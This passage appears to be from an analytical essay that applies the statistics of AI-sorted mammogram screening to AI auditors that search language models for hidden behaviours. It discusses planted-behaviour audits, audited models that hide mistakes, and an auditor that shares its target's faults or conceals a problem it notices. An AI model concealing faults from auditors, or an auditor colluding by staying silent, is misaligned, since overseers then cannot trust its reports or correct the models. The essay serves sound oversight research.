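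The 11 cancers were probably faint. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) states that in nearly all of these cases, only one of the two ordinary readers had noticed the cancer. ScreenPoint makes the software, so it has an interest in the result, but it acknowledges that its American and European approvals do not cover clearing mammograms without a human reader.

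A cancer that the computer cleared and both ordinary readers missed does not appear in the count of 252. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* suggests how many there might be. If nobody had read the lowest-scoring 54% of mammograms in a Norwegian sample, the programme would have lost only 1.6% of the cancers that its readers had found. But the same mammograms included those of 24.3% of the women who later had interval cancers. Two radiologists had already passed those women's mammograms, so leaving them unread would not have made the programme worse. Still, testing a computer only on cancers that people found makes it look more thorough than it is.

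### The arithmetic of sorting

Suppose 50 of 10,000 cases contain a target, and a computer flags 1,000 cases that include 45 of the 50. Prevalence is then 5 per 1,000 overall, 45 per 1,000 among the flagged cases and about 0.6 per 1,000 among the rest. Real sorting can separate cases even more sharply. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, radiologists found 0.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in the lowest of three risk groups, 10.4 in the middle one and 136 in the highest, which held 3.1% of the mammograms.

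People who find 70% of targets unaided would find 35 of the 50. If they read only the flagged cases and do no better, they find 70% of 45, or 31.5. To come out ahead, they must find more than 35 of the 45, which is 78%. In general, if the computer passes on a share *s* of the targets and people unaided find a share *h*, they must find more than

*h* / *s*

of the targets they receive. However well they read, the total can never exceed *s*.

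Sorting helps mainly because it makes a more lenient criterion practical. The next table shows what happens when the searcher from earlier examples (70% hits, 20% false alarms, d′ of 1.37) uses a more lenient criterion with the same d′.

| What the person reads | Hit rate on cases read | Targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 cases | 70% | 35 | 1,990 |
| The 1,000 flagged cases | 70% | 31.5 | 191 |
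| The 1,000 flagged cases, less strictly | 78% | 35 | about 260 |
| The 1,000 flagged cases, much less strictly | 90% | 40.5 | about 445 |

The last row has more hits than the first and less than a quarter as many false alarms. Real results would be worse, because clean cases that a computer flags tend to look suspicious to people too.

However, flagged targets are probably easier to find than average. If unaided readers find 75% of the 45 flagged targets and 25% of the other five, they still find 35 in total. To match that by reading only the flagged cases, they need to find 78% of the flagged targets instead of 75%. They can find fewer if someone still reads the unflagged cases, as in Sweden. If that reader finds half of the five targets there, the break-even hit rate on flagged cases drops to 72%, but the reader has to read 9,000 cases to find two or three targets.

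*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* proposes a similar calculation for hospitals. It counts the cancers that a radiologist would have found in the cases the computer cleared, and adjusts for any extra cancers that radiologists find in the cases they still read.

### Do people read sorted cases differently?

The prevalence effect suggests that people should find a larger share of targets in the flagged group and a smaller share in the rest. Hernström and colleagues hoped for a similar effect in MASAI, which they called a "beneficial bias". The hope was that radiologists would miss fewer cancers in exams with high scores, because they knew cancer was more likely there, and raise fewer false alarms in exams with low scores.

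The evidence for the flagged group is fairly encouraging. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms without telling them that half came from women with cancer. The radiologists found 81% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 33% of the healthy women. In the original screening, other radiologists had found 61% of the cancers and raised false alarms on about 2% of the healthy women.

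The gain came from the readers being more lenient. The d′ calculated from these rates fell from about 2.4 to 1.3. Some of that fall may come from the formula, and some surely comes from the original readers having earlier images and knowing about symptoms. A flagged group with 4.5% cancers would also change readers' behavior less than one with 50%. When the readers later saw the output of an AI system set for ordinary screening, their hits dropped to 75% and their false alarms to 14%, so the system's strict threshold partly cancelled the effect of prevalence.

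The PRAIM counts allow a rough comparison for the low-risk group. Among mammograms that the software tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 (1.3 per 10,000) when at least one of them used the AI software and 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000) when neither did. The lower rate would fit with the tag making radiologists miss more cancers, but the difference is only borderline statistically significant, and radiologists may have switched programs for tagged mammograms that looked odd. Recalls in this group were also slightly more common with the AI software, but if the tag had made radiologists stricter about whom to recall, they should have recalled fewer women.

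MASAI may provide a better answer. Its leader, Kristina Lång, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team is now scoring the control group's mammograms too. The team can then take mammograms with similar scores and compare how radiologists did when they could see the score with how they did when they couldn't.

### When an AI auditor searches first

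Anthropic's search of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 resembled the Córdoba trial more than the Swedish one, because people reviewed only what the AI auditor flagged.

Most of the features and transcripts in an audit have to go without a human reader, but a team can arrange the reading differently for the rest. On a short list of 100 features, an AI auditor can take the place of a second human auditor, with the AI and the human each reading everything separately. For a few thousand suspicious transcripts, the AI's score could determine whether one person or two people read each one.

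The limit *s* may be low. The best tool in *AuditBench* led the agent to the planted behaviour in 58% of runs, so on similar models even people who judged every report perfectly would catch the behaviour in at most 58% of runs. If they wrongly dismissed a fifth of the correct reports, that figure would fall to 46%.

People who judge an AI auditor's reports should therefore be more lenient than people who search raw material, at least when a follow-up test takes little effort. They should also expect the problem that the London arbitrators had. An AI auditor may correctly report that a model hides its mistakes but cite a transcript in which the model doesn't do so. Whoever checks the transcript will reject the report and may miss the real problem. Correct reports should be easier to accept if the AI auditor has to give the exact passage and feature, and an experiment that would confirm the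 claim. If the cited passage doesn't support the claim, the team could start a new run on the same suspicion before dismissing it.

### Checking what the AI auditor passed over

A team can have people read a random sample of the unflagged material, but finding no targets in a small sample proves little. In the earlier example, five targets remain among 9,000 unflagged cases. Someone who reads 500 of these at random and recognises 70% of targets has only an 18% chance of finding any. They would have to read about 5,800 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

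If a sample of 500 cases contains no targets, the remainder could still contain as many as 77, more than the computer flagged. Such a sample can reveal that the sorting has failed badly, but it can't show that the sorting works well. Planted cases are more useful for that.

People could find more problems for the same effort by reading the cases that scored just below the cut-off. In the American mammograms, the middle risk group had about 17 times as many cancers per 1,000 as the lowest. Reading only those cases would miss any problem that the AI auditor rated as clearly harmless, so some cases should still be chosen at random.

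Whether people should see the AI auditor's score depends on why they are reading. If they want to get through flagged material efficiently, the score may help them set a sensible criterion, as the Swedish team hoped. If they want to check the AI auditor, they should read without the score, with flagged and unflagged cases mixed together. Otherwise, they will know when they are reading unflagged cases that targets are extremely rare.

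### When the AI auditor shares the fault

A computer is useful as a second reader partly because it misses different cancers than people do. In the Norwegian sample, the computer had given its highest risk score to 40% of interval cancers, although the radiologists had passed them as normal.

An AI auditor may miss a fault in another model because it has the same fault. Anthropic used an auditor built on Claude to inspect Claude models, and the auditor and those models probably shared much of their training. If that training taught both that leaving out an awkward caveat is normal, the auditor might read the evidence correctly and see nothing to report. An auditor that had learned to conceal things might notice a problem and not report it. Radiology has no equivalent, so we can't use its experiments to estimate how common these failures would be.

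Tests with planted problems would tend to hide the weakness, because the team trains the behaviour into the target but not into the auditor. Suppose an AI auditor finds 70% of planted problems, but shares a fifth of the target's natural problems and finds only 10% of those. If it finds 70% of the rest, it would find 58% of natural problems overall.

Running the same AI auditor again would not help much. An auditor from another developer might help, although the two would have been trained on much of the same text, and an outside model may not have access to the internals. Human readers of a random sample are the most independent check, provided that they read the original views and not the AI auditor's summaries.

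Researchers could measure the effect by training a hidden behaviour into a target model and into one copy of the AI auditor. They would give a second copy the same amount of training in an unrelated habit, because any extra training might make an auditor worse. If the first copy misses the hidden behaviour more often than the second, the cause is that it shares the behaviour. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 50% would take about 95 independent audits with each copy, spread over many different behaviours.
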